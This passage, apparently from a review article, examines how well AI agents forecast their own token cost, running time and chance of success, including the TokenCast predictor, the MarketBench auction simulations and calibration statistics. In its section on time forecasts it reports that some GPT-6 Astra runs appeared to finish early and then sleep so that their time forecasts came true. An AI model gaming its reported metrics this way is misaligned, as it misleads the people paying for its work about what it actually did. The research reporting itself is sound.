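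Human judgements of difficulty were also a weak guide to token usage. Professional developers had estimated how long each task would take a person, and the rank correlation (Kendall's) between their ratings and the agents' token usage was 0.32. Of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The developers' ratings may still have been at least as informative as the agents' forecasts, because Kendall's coefficient usually gives lower numbers than Pearson's. For normally distributed data, a Kendall coefficient of 0.32 corresponds to a Pearson coefficient of nearly 0.5, though the conversion is rough here because token usage isn't normally distributed.

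Overconfidence about success may explain part of the underestimation. The models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, and about two million for Kimi K2. An agent that wrongly expects to succeed will therefore tend to forecast too few tokens, although Bai and colleagues did not test this link. The extra tokens often achieved nothing. In the most expensive runs, agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files.

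### Why input tokens are hard to foresee

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so at each step the scaffold resends the whole history, including the task, the files the model has opened, the results of its commands and its earlier messages. Each new piece of text therefore adds to the input of every later step.

Suppose an agent takes 30 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens to the history. A simple sum gives 60,000 tokens. But the model reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 60,000 at the last, so the total is

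2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 30) = 2,000 × 465 = 930,000

The total input grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. If the agent needs 40 steps instead of 30, it uses 1.64 million input tokens, which is 76% more. The agent can't know before it starts how many steps it will need, because that depends on what it finds and whether its first fix works.

The gap is smaller in money than in tokens, because developers charge less for text that the model has recently processed. Bai and colleagues list GPT-5's prices as $1.25 per million new input tokens and $0.125 per million repeated ones. At those prices, the 60,000 new tokens in the example cost $0.075 and the 870,000 repeated ones cost $0.109. An agent that left out the repeated tokens would underestimate the token count by a factor of 15.5, but the cost by a factor of only about 2.5. Repeated text was still the largest cost for Sonnet 4.5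 at every stage of the work, even at the discounted rate.

### Variation between runs

The twofold difference in cost mentioned earlier is between the most and least expensive of one model's four runs on a task, averaged over all 500 tasks. In the most extreme case that Bai and colleagues report, runs of the same task differed by a factor of 30 in total tokens. A principal should plan for the average but set a spending limit in case a run comes closer to the extreme.

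Such ratios also tend to rise with the number of runs, since more runs make an extreme one more likely. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which three models answered competition mathematics questions six times each. It counted their thinking tokens, the hidden reasoning that developers bill as output. The largest count was on average 2.6 times the smallest, and at most 9.7 times.

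If the logarithms of the costs follow a bell curve, then with a twofold gap between the highest and lowest of four runs, even a forecaster who knew the median cost of every task would typically be off by a factor of about 1.3 on a single run. This chance variation doesn't explain the weak correlations in the agents' forecasts, because Bai and colleagues averaged token usage over the four runs, which removes much of it.

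### Forecasts that follow the run

A forecaster can improve on an initial estimate by updating it as the agent works. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) built a statistical predictor that updates its forecast after every call to the model, without asking any language model for an estimate. They trained and tested it on 11,712 recorded runs of 240 tasks, covering six models, two scaffolds and four benchmarks.

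TokenCast handles the repeated history explicitly. It divides a run into segments and describes each by three numbers: the number of calls n, the growth of the history g, and a remainder b. If the history has length L when the segment starts, the segment uses nL + b tokens. When segment B follows segment A, each of B's calls also has to read the text that A added. Measured from A's starting point, the remainder for both segments together is

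b_A + b_B + n_B × g_A

and the last term is the cost of carrying A's text through B. TokenCast predicts these numbers with decision-tree models, using features such as the task description, recent token usage, failed commands and unfinished items on the agent's to-do list. It also predicts the remaining cost directly, and a further model combines the two forecasts.

One run shows why the number of calls matters so much. An agent running Qwen3.8-27B had to answer a question about a long document. It found its answer in the first call, which read 129,714 tokens, but failed to save it because the answer file already existed. Sorting out the files took five more calls, each of which reread the document. The total was 6 × 129,714 + 9,181 = 787,465 tokens. TokenCast had forecast about 526,000 at the start and raised its forecast to 835,000 after the failed save.

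Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast's forecasts with the agents' own and with a constant forecast, the median cost of past tasks. These are the average errors for GPT-5.4 on SWE-bench Verified, in tokens and as a share of the average amount to be forecast.

| Forecast | Constant | GPT-5.4's own forecast | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost, before the start | 179,000 (38%) | 152,000 (32%) | 144,000 (30%) |
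| Remaining cost, after each call | 130,000 (45%) | 126,000 (44%) | 80,000 (28%) |

TokenCast's error nearly halved during the run, mainly because there was less left to forecast. The error hardly changed relative to the remaining cost, while the agent's own forecasts got worse by that measure and ended up barely better than the constant forecast. Across all the models and benchmarks, TokenCast's error after each call was on average 28% lower than the best competing method's.

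Before a task starts, when a principal has to choose an agent, TokenCast had no such advantage. The agents' own forecasts had lower error than TokenCast's in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and benchmark. They also beat the constant forecast in all 24, by 12% to 30%, which suggests that asking agents about cost can give a principal information that its records do not contain. By contrast, a constant would have beaten most of the forecasts of success on SWE-bench Pro.

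The result is hard to reconcile with severe underestimation like that in Bai and colleagues' experiment, since forecasts near zero would have had an average error of about 476,000 tokens for GPT-5.4. The forecasts may have been better because most of the models were newer, or because they were told in the prompt that rereading old text in a later request adds to the total.

TokenCast also needs records of similar work. On kinds of task missing from its training data, its errors during the run were 31% to 47% larger than those of the agents' own forecasts. Adding 20 tasks of the new kind made TokenCast's errors 15% to 18% smaller. Its initial forecasts were also slightly worse than the constant when Ouyang and colleagues trained it on runs in one scaffold and tested it in the other. An agent's own estimate is therefore most useful to a principal that has little or no record of the agent doing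 that kind of work in its current scaffold.

The agents' stated ranges were much too narrow. They should have contained 90% of the costs, but contained 52.7% when stated before starting and 77.0% when stated after each call. TokenCast's ranges contained 82.0% before starting and 91.2% after each call. Its initial ranges were about twice as wide as the agents', but their interval score, for which lower is better, was less than half as high. The comparison favours TokenCast because Ouyang and colleagues had adjusted its ranges using separate tasks and left the agents' ranges as stated. A principal could widen an agent's ranges in the same way once it had enough past results.

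*BAGEN* (2026) gives an agent a token limit part-way through a task and asks for the narrowest range that will still cover its remaining usage. If the agent doesn't expect to finish within the limit, it should answer "impossible" instead.

To see whether such forecasts save money, Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 recorded GPT-5.4 runs under seven spending limits. Stopping a run as soon as TokenCast predicted that it would exceed the limit used 21% fewer tokens on average than letting it run until it hit the limit, and just as many runs reached their recorded end. The replay did not check whether those runs had solved their tasks. When GPT-5.4 instead made a new forecast after each call, the forecasts alone used 166,000 tokens per run, almost as many as the 173,000 that the average run used in total under TokenCast.

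### List prices

A principal might avoid forecasts by comparing developers' published prices. Chen and colleagues tested this with eight models on nine sets of questions, taking the sum of a model's input and output prices as its list price. In 55 of 252 comparisons (21.8%), the model with the lower list price cost more to run. For example, Gemini 3 Flash, with a list price of $3.50, cost $643 to run on all the questions, while GPT-5.2, with a list price of $15.75, cost $527. In a revised version from May 2026, which used 12 sets and included agent tasks, the model with the lower list price cost more in 32% of comparisons.

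The main cause of the reversals was the number of thinking tokens each model used. On one lottery problem that both models solved, GPT-5.2 used fewer than 600 thinking tokens and Gemini 3 Flash used more than 11,000. When Chen and colleagues left thinking tokens out of the calculation, the number of reversals fell by 70%. In the revised version, they also attribute cost differences to the number of turns, since one model sometimes took ten times as many as another on the same query.

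In the most extreme reversal, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one set of questions despite a lower list price. This comparison is less informative than it looks because Haiku ran with extended thinking switched off. The largest cost gap between Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which both used thinking, was about sixfold.

A model's name doesn't include settings such as reasoning effort, or the scaffold. In a small comparison on five problems, Moon found that GPT-5.4-mini solved four at both low and high reasoning effort, but cost four times as much at high. A principal could also learn from an agent's record how much it usually spends. Bai and colleagues found that models ranked much the same by token usage on tasks they all solved as on tasks none of them solved, so some agents consistently use more tokens than others.

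### Forecasts of time

Models tend to underestimate how many tokens a task will take and overestimate how long it will take. In Garikaparthi's experiment, GPT-5 and GPT-4o forecast tens of seconds or minutes for tasks that often took only a few seconds, probably because they had learned from their training text how long such tasks take people. Prompts don't include the speed of a model's hardware or how busy the servers are. On six longer tasks with tools, the estimates were still wrong by a factor of 5 to 10.

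Garikaparthi also asked models which of two tasks would take longer. They were almost always right about randomly chosen pairs, but GPT-5 was right on only 2 of 11 pairs in which the task that looked harder was quicker. These pairs were a hard test because the two times could be as close as 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, a difference a principal would rarely care about.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested newer models in their usual scaffolds, with access to a clock, and again found that most forecasts were too high. Unlike with token cost, an agent can deliberately make its forecast of running time come true. When asked to work for a set time, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished within 5% of it in 63% of runs, while Anthropic's Fable 5.1 did so in only 4%. But in 14 of the 158 Astra runs they reviewed, the agent appeared to finish early and then slept. A principal that rewards accurate time forecasts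 may therefore pay agents to wait.

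## What happens when self-reports are turned into bids

A bid turns an agent's forecasts of success and cost into a price. In MarketBench, Fradkin and Krishnan tested whether current models forecast well enough for bidding to work. Besides running the live market described earlier, they built a theoretical model of when bidding helps, collected forecasts from six models and simulated auctions with bids computed from those forecasts.

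### When bidding should beat simpler rules

The theoretical model has a principal, who gains v from a finished task, and two agents. Agent H is more capable on average but costs more to run (c_H) than agent L (c_L). Agent i completes a task of difficulty d if a_i + ε_i ≥ d, where a_i is its average capability and ε_i is how well the particular task suits it. The principal pays only for success. Each agent learns its ε_i before bidding, so it knows whether it will succeed. It bids its cost if it will succeed and otherwise does not bid. The principal accepts the lowest bid.

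Fradkin and Krishnan prove that if v > c_H > c_L > 0, this market does at least as well as always using H, always using L, or running both at once. It uses L whenever L can do the task, H when only H can, and neither when both would fail. To see how large the gains can be, suppose a finished task is worth 100, H costs 20, and L costs 5. Both agents can do 40% of the tasks, only H can do another 30%, only L can do another 10%, and neither can do the remaining 20%.

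| Rule | Tasks completed | Average cost | Average surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always H | 70% | 20 | 50 |
| Always L | 50% | 5 | 45 |
| Both at once | 80% | 25 | 55 |
| L first, then H if L fails | 80% | 15 | 65 |
| Market with fully informed agents | 80% | 8.5 | 71.5 |

Fradkin and Krishnan's comparison omits the rule of trying L first and H only if L fails. That rule takes longer and needs a test to detect failure, but here it achieves most of the market's advantage without any self-reports from the agents.

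The market's advantage depends on the agents knowing ε_i. If each agent knew only its average success rate, L would have to bid 5/0.5 = 10 to break even and H would have to bid 20/0.7 = 28.6. L would then win every task, and always using L is the worst rule in the table.

As noted earlier, even modest information that the principal lacks would be enough, but some evidence suggests that models have little of it. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) describes tests with five model families in which models predicted the correctness of their own answers no better than that of another model's answers. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) used probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. Probes of other models predicted a model's correctness as well as probes of the model itself did on mathematical questions, and did so for two of three models on factual questions.

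Both studies used questions rather than long tasks with tools. Models also tend to get the same questions right, so a full test set can hide an advantage on the questions where they differ, which are the ones that matter when choosing an agent. Neither study covers what an operator knows about its own scaffold.

### Forecasts for 93 repairs

Fradkin and Krishnan's benchmark used 93 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a set of bug reports from about a dozen Python projects. Each model received the full report and the commands that would test the fix. It estimated its chance of completing the task in one attempt and the total tokens it would use. The outcomes came from runs in a scaffold that provided a shell, test feedback and several rounds of revision.

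| Model | Pass rate | Mean forecast | Forecast minus pass rate (points) | Brier skill | Forecast tokens | Actual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 80.6% | 92.9% | +12.3 | −0.111 | 1,800 | 56,000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.6% | 76.5% | −4.1 | +0.060 | 14,800 | 35,800 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.4% | 75.8% | −1.6 | +0.018 | 18,300 | 53,100 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 79.6% | 66.3% | −13.3 | −0.111 | 2,600 | 4,000 |
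| GPT-5.2 | 80.6% | 63.2% | −17.4 | −0.195 | 2,900 | 25,000 |
| GPT-5-mini | 75.3% | 61.4% | −13.9 | −0.305 | 2,600 | 28,300 |

Brier skill is 1 minus the ratio of a model's Brier score to that of a constant forecast equal to the model's pass rate. A positive value means the model's forecasts were more accurate than the constant one. Only the two Claude models had positive skill, and it was small.

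With 93 tasks, each pass rate has a standard error of about four points, so the results give little reason to think any of these models was more capable than the others. Yet their average forecasts ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro was overconfident by 12 points and GPT-5.2 was underconfident by 17.

Correcting these average errors would make most of the models' forecasts about as informative as their own pass rates. An average error adds its square to the Brier score, so its contribution is easy to remove. If GPT-5.2 had added 17 points to every forecast, its skill would have been almost exactly zero. The same kind of shift would bring GPT-5.2-pro and Gemini 3 Pro close to zero and Opus 4.5 to about +0.07. GPT-5-mini would still be at about −0.20, because its forecasts varied widely between tasks without following the outcomes closely.

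### From a forecast to a bid

Suppose a model receives b if it succeeds, pays a penalty K if it fails, and pays c for its tokens either way. Its expected profit is p × b − (1 − p) × K − c. Setting this to zero gives the break-even bid:

b = (c + K × (1 − p)) / p

Fradkin and Krishnan set the penalty at $2 and computed every bid from the model's own forecasts. Each simulated auction had one bidder and a reserve price, the most the principal would pay, drawn at random between $0 and $1. A model won if it bid less than the reserve price, and it received that price if it succeeded, whatever it had bid. Bidding more than the computed amount would only have lost the model profitable work, and bidding less would have won it work at a loss.

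These are the bids for a model whose attempt costs $0.10.

| Stated chance of success | Break-even bid | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 93% | $0.26 | 74% |
| 80% | $0.63 | 38% |
| 70% | $1.00 | 0% |
| 60% | $1.50 | 0% |

Even with free tokens, a model that states less than two-thirds can never win, because the expected penalty alone pushes its bid above $1.

This explains why models with the same pass rate had such different results. Gemini 3 Pro's success forecasts averaged 93%, and its token estimates were so low that its estimated cost was close to zero. It therefore typically bid about 2 × 0.071 / 0.929 = $0.15. A bid of that size wins 85% of the time, and the model won 84.6% of its auctions. GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63% gives a bid of about $1.17. It could win only on tasks where its forecast was much higher than usual, and it won 5.4% of its auctions. GPT-5-mini had an even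 lower average forecast but won 21.6%, because its forecasts were erratic and so were more often high enough to win.

The models never bid against each other in this simulation. If they had, Gemini 3 Pro would have won these tasks over GPT-5.2 at these typical bids.

The size of the gap also depends on the penalty. If the penalty were $0.20 instead of $2, typical bids would be about $0.02 for Gemini 3 Pro and $0.12 for GPT-5.2, and the models would win about 98% and 88% of their auctions, respectively. Fradkin and Krishnan did not report results for other penalties or ranges of reserve prices. Because the $2 penalty is twice the highest possible payment, errors about success matter far more than errors about cost, at least for cheap models. If GPT-5.2 states a 63% chance of success instead of 81%, its bid rises by nearly 70 cents. Its attempts cost about 2 cents each, judging by its profit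 under perfect information, so even underestimating its token use tenfold would change its bid by only about 3 cents.

### What the errors cost

Underconfidence can look harmless because the agent delivers more than it promised, but in an auction it means that capable agents don't get the work. Let p now be the model's true chance of success and b its break-even bid at that chance. At a reserve price r, it earns p × (r − b) on average. It wins only when r is above b, so its average profit per auction is

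p × (1 − b)² / 2

If GPT-5.2 had stated its pass rate of 81% for every task, it would have bid about $0.51 and earned about $0.10 per task. Its actual bids won only 5.4% of its auctions. Even if it had succeeded at every task it won and been paid the highest possible reserve price each time, it would have earned at most $0.054 per task.

The principal also loses when GPT-5.2 bids above the reserve price, because a task that the model would probably have completed goes to another agent or remains undone. Underconfidence is harder to discover than overconfidence, since an overconfident agent's failures show up in its record, while an underconfident agent wins so little work that the principal collects few outcomes that could correct the mistake.

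Fradkin and Krishnan report that Gemini 3 Pro made the largest realised profit, $0.303 per task, but this figure does not fit the rules of the auction and so is weak evidence that overconfidence is profitable. Gemini 3 Pro failed 18 of the 93 tasks and the average reserve price was $0.50, so its revenue could not have exceeded 0.806 × $0.50 = $0.40 per task. To keep $0.30 of that, it would have had to avoid winning about three-quarters of the tasks it was going to fail. Its negative Brier skill makes it very unlikely that it could predict those failures well enough to do so.

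The published profit is close to what the model would earn if it received the reserve price minus its bid for each success and paid nothing for each failure. Charging the $2 penalty for each failure would reduce Gemini 3 Pro's profit to about $0.05, if it failed as often on the tasks it won as on the rest. That is about half of what it would have earned by stating 81% every time. This problem makes the realised profits unreliable but doesn't affect the win rates.

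Good calibration alone would still leave most of the possible profit unearned. GPT-5.2 would earn $0.385 per task if it bid on exactly the tasks it could complete, almost four times what it would earn by always stating an 81% chance of success. To get closer to $0.385, its estimates would have to distinguish the tasks it can complete from those it can't.

### Giving each model its record

Fradkin and Krishnan then tried to improve the forecasts by adding a short summary of the model's record to the prompt. The summary gave the model's pass rate on the other tasks, its average forecast, how far it was over- or underconfident, and how many times more tokens it used than it had forecast. It also included the model's results on other tasks from the same software project if the model had attempted at least five. For one task from the mathematics library SymPy, Opus 4.5's summary listed a pass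 rate of 81.5% on the other 92 tasks, compared with an average forecast of 76.6%, and a pass rate of 85.7% on the 21 other SymPy tasks, compared with an average forecast of 68.0%. Fradkin and Krishnan instructed the model to start from these figures and adjust them to the task.

| Average over six models | Without the record | With the record |
|---|---|---|
| Mean forecast (pass rate 79.0%) | 72.7% | 80.6% |
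| Brier score | 0.1835 | 0.1693 |
| ECE | 0.1065 | 0.0616 |
| Realised profit per task | $0.085 | $0.082 |

The Brier score improved by 0.014, the same amount as subtracting each model's average error from its forecasts would have achieved. The models therefore seem to have used the summary of their records mainly to shift their forecasts up or down, with no sign that they became better at telling tasks apart. Forecasting each model's pass rate for every task would have scored about 0.166, still slightly better than the models did with the summary. A principal with the data to write such a summary could do as well by using the pass rates directly.

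The change in profit is hard to interpret because the published profits appear to leave out the penalties that Gemini 3 Pro should have paid for its failures. The summary moved wins from Gemini 3 Pro to the OpenAI models, so profit may well have risen if those penalties are counted, as the stated rules require.

### The live market

The live experiment used 50 of the 93 tasks. Fradkin and Krishnan compared the market with GPT-5.2 working alone and with a central router, a single call to GPT-5.2-pro that read the tasks and assigned a model to each. Every condition allowed two attempts per task.

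| Condition | Tasks completed out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Market, first run | 29 |
| Market, second run | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 alone | 24 |
| Central router | 27 |
| Market, with each model's record | 28 |

The two runs of the same market differ by six tasks, more than the gap between the first run and any other condition. Of the 50 tasks, 18 were completed by both the first market run and GPT-5.2, 11 by the market only, six by GPT-5.2 only, and 15 by neither. The market's true advantage over GPT-5.2 could plausibly be anywhere from −6 to +26 percentage points (p = 0.3).

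Variation of this size is normal for small tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports ten runs of each setup on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of a setup were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart, and the standard deviation was often around 1.5 points. On 50 tasks, the standard deviation would be about 5 points, so two identical runs would often differ by three tasks or more. A market adds variation because the bids and assignments can also change. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) calculates that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a real difference of a dozen points only about half the time.

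The experiment therefore cannot rank the market, the router and the single model. The two market runs averaged 26 completed tasks, between GPT-5.2's 24 and the router's 27. In *Agent, Know Thyself! (and bid accordingly)*, a post written with Fradkin, Krishnan concludes that the router, acting as a central planner, beat the market and that access to several models was what helped. Both may be true, but the first conclusion rests on the router's 27 against 23 in one market run, and the second on 29 in the other run against GPT-5.2's 24. The router also had summaries of the models' reputations, which the bidders in the second market run did not. When the bidders could see their records, the market completed 28 tasks. The post's advice on replacing existing routing rules with a market is "probably not yet", which is reasonable given that nobody has shown a benefit.

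Fradkin and Krishnan attribute the weaker second run mainly to Gemini 3 Pro, which bid aggressively, won often and performed poorly. The scoring rule did little to prevent this, even though it penalises failure in proportion to 0.5 + p, where p is the bidder's stated chance of success. The rule still favours the more confident bidder when choosing the winner, because the expected penalty is proportional to (1 − p) × (0.5 + p), which falls from 0.44 at a stated chance of 60% to 0.10 at 93%.

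The version with records used a stricter rule than the benchmark. A model had to start from its past pass rate minus any past overconfidence, and could go higher only if it found evidence that the task was unusually easy. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both had a pass rate of 80.6% on the benchmark, but under this rule Gemini 3 Pro would start at 80.6 − 12.3 = 68.3% and GPT-5.2 at 80.6%. This corrects for overconfidence twice, because the pass rate is already the right starting point. The rule may still have kept Gemini 3 Pro from winning too often, but the difference between 28 and 23 is too small to tell.

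### Which scaffold did the models have in mind?

One difference in the live experiment is too large to be due to chance. GPT-5.2 dropped from 74% in the scaffold that supplied the benchmark results to 48% in the live scaffold, where it had no shell and could not test or revise its patches.

Differences between well-equipped scaffolds are usually much smaller. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and repeated identical runs to measure noise. No scaffold was consistently best. In most comparisons with enough tasks to bound the difference between scaffolds, it was at most 5 points. The exceptions depended on the model. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the others with Qwen3.8-27B, but 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a small set of hard tasks. All three scaffolds let the model run commands and revise its work, even mini-SWE-agent,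 which offers only a command line. The 26-point drop in MarketBench therefore probably comes from missing those basic abilities.

An agent's scaffold affects its cost more than its success rate. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) reports that the same model's pass rates in three scaffolds were at most 8 points apart, but tokens per completed task differed by a factor of about 40. Some of that gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Liu and Han priced each run's tokens from a single list for each model and found that costs differed between scaffolds by under 10% for some models and by a factor of three or four for another. A token forecast therefore means little unless the agent knows which scaffold it will work in.

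Fradkin and Krishnan's forecast prompt did not describe the scaffold. A model asked about "one attempt" could reasonably imagine writing a single patch without running anything, which is how the live scaffold worked. GPT-5.2's average forecast of 63% was 17 points too low for the scaffold that produced the benchmark results, but it would have been about 15 points too high for the live scaffold, even with a second attempt allowed. Some of the apparent underconfidence may therefore come from the prompt rather than the model's view of its own ability.

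The same applies to tokens. Forecasts of 1,800 and 2,900 tokens are plausible for writing one patch, but far too low for an agent that reads files, runs tests and tries again. The question can't fully explain the low forecasts, because Bai, Huang and colleagues also found underestimates from agents that had inspected the repository in the scaffold where they would work.

Fradkin and Krishnan's main text also seems to misstate the models' token forecasts. It gives the median ratio of forecast to actual tokens as 0.02, apparently using Gemini 3 Pro's figure for the whole group. In their own table, Gemini's ratio is the lowest, at about 0.03, and the other models' ratios range from 0.09 to 0.67. Their appendix gives an overall median of 0.19, and Krishnan's post gives 0.2 for all the models and 0.02 for Gemini alone. The post later repeats the mistake when it says the record summary raised the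 ratio from 0.02 to 0.25. The actual increase was from 0.19 to 0.25, so models given their records still forecast only about a quarter of the tokens they used.

The actual token counts may be too low. Fradkin and Krishnan inferred them from the cost of each run and an average price per token, which gives about 25,000 for GPT-5.2 in the better scaffold. In the live scaffold, GPT-5.2 used about 87,000 tokens per task over at most two attempts, although it could not run commands there. If the first figure omits some tokens, the models' underestimates were larger than they appear.

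In another follow-up, GPT-5.2 worked through OpenAI's Codex with twice the time limit and completed 35 of the 50 tasks. It used 321 million tokens, compared with 4.4 million when working alone in the live scaffold. Fradkin and Krishnan conclude that a bid should eventually be a schedule showing how the chance of success and the completion time change with the token budget. A principal could then pay for a larger budget only where it helps. Agents would need even better self-knowledge to make such bids, since they would have to forecast well at every budget.

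### Easy tasks and hard tasks

GPT-5.2 looks underconfident on these tasks, while its close relative GPT-5.2-Codex looked very overconfident on the harder SWE-bench Pro tasks. Their average forecasts were similar, at 63% and 70%, but their success rates were 81% and 35%. Gemini 3 Pro's forecast also barely changed, from 93% on these tasks to 99% on SWE-bench Pro, while its success rate fell from 81% to 22%. Only Opus 4.5 gave a lower forecast on SWE-bench Pro, 64% instead of 77%, but its success rate fell by more than 50 points.

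Psychologists call this pattern the hard-easy effect. People's confidence changes less with difficulty than their accuracy does, so the same person is overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in a preregistered study of 11 models. In one test, the models received a person's sex and minimum age, guessed the age at which the person would die, and stated their confidence that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. Official US life tables supplied the true probability, so the researchers could vary the difficulty without changing the kind of question. For the one-year range, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, when the true chance was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, it averaged 80.5%, when the true chance was 92.0%.

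The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the reasoning models that Michael and colleagues tested. Their stated confidence also followed the true probabilities much more closely, with an average correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models. But the difficulty of a question about lifespan is obvious, since a range of one year is harder to hit than one of 20. It is often difficult to tell from a bug report how hard the repair will be, so the effect could be stronger there.

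Comparing the two coding benchmarks isn't a controlled test of this explanation. Kaddour and colleagues let the forecasting agent read the code before answering, while the models in MarketBench had only the bug report and test commands. The prompts also differed, and GPT-5.2-Codex is a different version of the model. Still, success rates changed so much more than forecasts did that difficulty is probably the main reason.

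A principal therefore cannot treat an agent as overconfident or underconfident in general. Adding 17 points to every forecast would have corrected GPT-5.2's average forecast on these tasks. On SWE-bench Pro, the same adjustment would have raised GPT-5.2-Codex's average forecast from 70% to 87%, although it completed only 35% of the tasks.

### Bids learned from revenue

If models can't forecast their own results well, a market can compute their bids without asking them. Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, citing the models' errors in MarketBench as their reason. In their design, each agent buys the partly finished work at an auction, improves it, and sells it to the next agent. The last agent receives the reward for the finished task. The work is worth the price an agent can expect to sell it for, minus the cost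 of running that agent's language model.

A small neural network estimates this value for each agent from the current state of the work, and it learns from the revenue the agent receives. The language model does not change and never outputs a probability. In auctions where the winner pays its own bid, the network also learns how far below its estimate to bid, since an agent that pays the full value makes no profit.

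Gemp and colleagues found that as long as several similar agents competed for each step, agents could stay profitable and the market completed more tasks than centrally directed systems. If a step had only one possible buyer, that buyer could offer almost nothing, and the agents before it could no longer cover their costs. Competition is therefore necessary even when bids do not depend on self-reports.

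The learned bids also depend on past revenue. A new agent, or one facing an unfamiliar kind of task, has no relevant revenue history, so a self-report would be most useful in these cases if the principal could trust it. Agora asks the models for their confidence and corrects their answers before using them.

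## Statistical tests of an agent's record

Before correcting an agent's estimates, a principal needs to know whether they are wrong and by how much. The evidence is a log of the agent's stated probability of success on each task and whether it succeeded. Many of the methods for analysing these logs come from weather forecasting. A weather service finds out whether it rained regardless of its forecast, but a principal sees results only for the agents it chose. This can make even a well-calibrated agent look overconfident.

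### The overall gap

The simplest test compares the number of tasks an agent completed with the number it should have completed according to its own forecasts. If the stated probabilities r are right and the tasks are independent, the number of successes has mean Σr and variance Σr(1 − r). The test statistic is

z = (Σy − Σr) / √Σr(1 − r)

where y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A calibrated agent will have a z outside ±1.96 only about 5% of the time. GPT-5.2's underconfidence of 17 points on MarketBench's 93 tasks gives a z of about 3.5 or more, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. Opus 4.5's gap of four points is only about one standard error, and a calibrated agent would often show one as large.

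NIST's *Sample sizes required*, part of a statistics handbook from the US standards institute, derives the number of observations needed to tell a true proportion p₁ from a claimed one p₀. For a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting the error (80% power), the number is

n = [(1.96 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

| Stated chance | True chance | Tasks needed |
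|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.75 | about 40 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | about 85 |
| 0.90 | 0.85 | about 315 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | about 980 |

Detecting a 5-point gap takes almost eight times as many tasks as detecting a 15-point gap. The second and fourth rows both describe agents that fail twice as often as they state, but the error takes far more tasks to detect in the agent that rarely fails. *The Verification Tax* (Wang, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the expected number of failures (the number of tasks times the failure rate) is below about one, no method can detect miscalibration of the same size as the failure rate.

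These figures apply when task outcomes are independent. Repairs to the same software project tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than the same number of independent tasks. If the tasks come in groups of ten and outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the principal needs 1.9 times as many tasks, or about 76 instead of 40.

### Reliability diagrams

An agent's average stated probability can match its overall success rate even when it is wrong at particular probabilities, for instance if it completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 90% chance of success and 70% of those to which it gives a 50% chance. A reliability diagram shows such errors by plotting the success rate against the stated probability, usually after grouping similar forecasts into bins. A calibrated agent's points lie near the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence.

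When a reliability diagram has few tasks per bin, its points scatter widely. An agent that correctly states an 80% chance of success for each of ten tasks will still complete six or fewer of them 12% of the time. The diagram also depends on where the bins begin and end. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, let the data determine the bins. Their method sorts the tasks by stated probability and merges neighbouring groups wherever the success rate falls as the stated probability rises. Suppose an agent states 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for five tasks, and the outcomes are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1. The task at 0.6 succeeded and the task at 0.7 failed, so the method merges them into a group with a success rate of 0.5. The estimated success rates for the five tasks are then 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

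A later paper with the same main title, *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023), adds consistency bands to these diagrams. The bands show how far the curve could stray from the diagonal by chance if every stated probability were right. A principal can compute the bands by repeatedly simulating outcomes from the agent's stated probabilities and redrawing the curve each time.

### Small samples inflate ECE

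ECE averages the absolute gaps across bins, so chance deviations in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. If a perfectly calibrated agent makes 100 forecasts, spread evenly over ten bins, its measured ECE will average about 0.10 rather than zero. With 1,000 forecasts, the average would be about 0.03.

The values of 0.24 to 0.77 that Kaddour and colleagues measured on 100 tasks are too large to result from this bias, but small values could. MarketBench's models had an average ECE of 0.06 after they saw their records. A perfectly calibrated agent would average about 0.07 on 93 tasks if its forecasts were near 80% and fell evenly into four bins, so those models may have had no measurable calibration error left.

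Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured the bias of ECE by simulating classifiers whose true calibration error they knew. The bias was largest for perfectly calibrated classifiers. Bins with equal numbers of forecasts gave less bias than bins of equal width, because most of a confident classifier's forecasts fall in the top equal-width bin and the others are nearly empty. Two estimators did better than standard ECE. One subtracts an estimate of the chance error in each bin, and the other uses the largest number of equal-count bins for which the success rate rises from each bin to the next. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive the number of bins that minimises the bias. The method in *V-ECE* (2026) fits the relation between forecasts and outcomes on one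 set of tasks and measures the error on another, so noise in the fitted curve can only lower the estimate.

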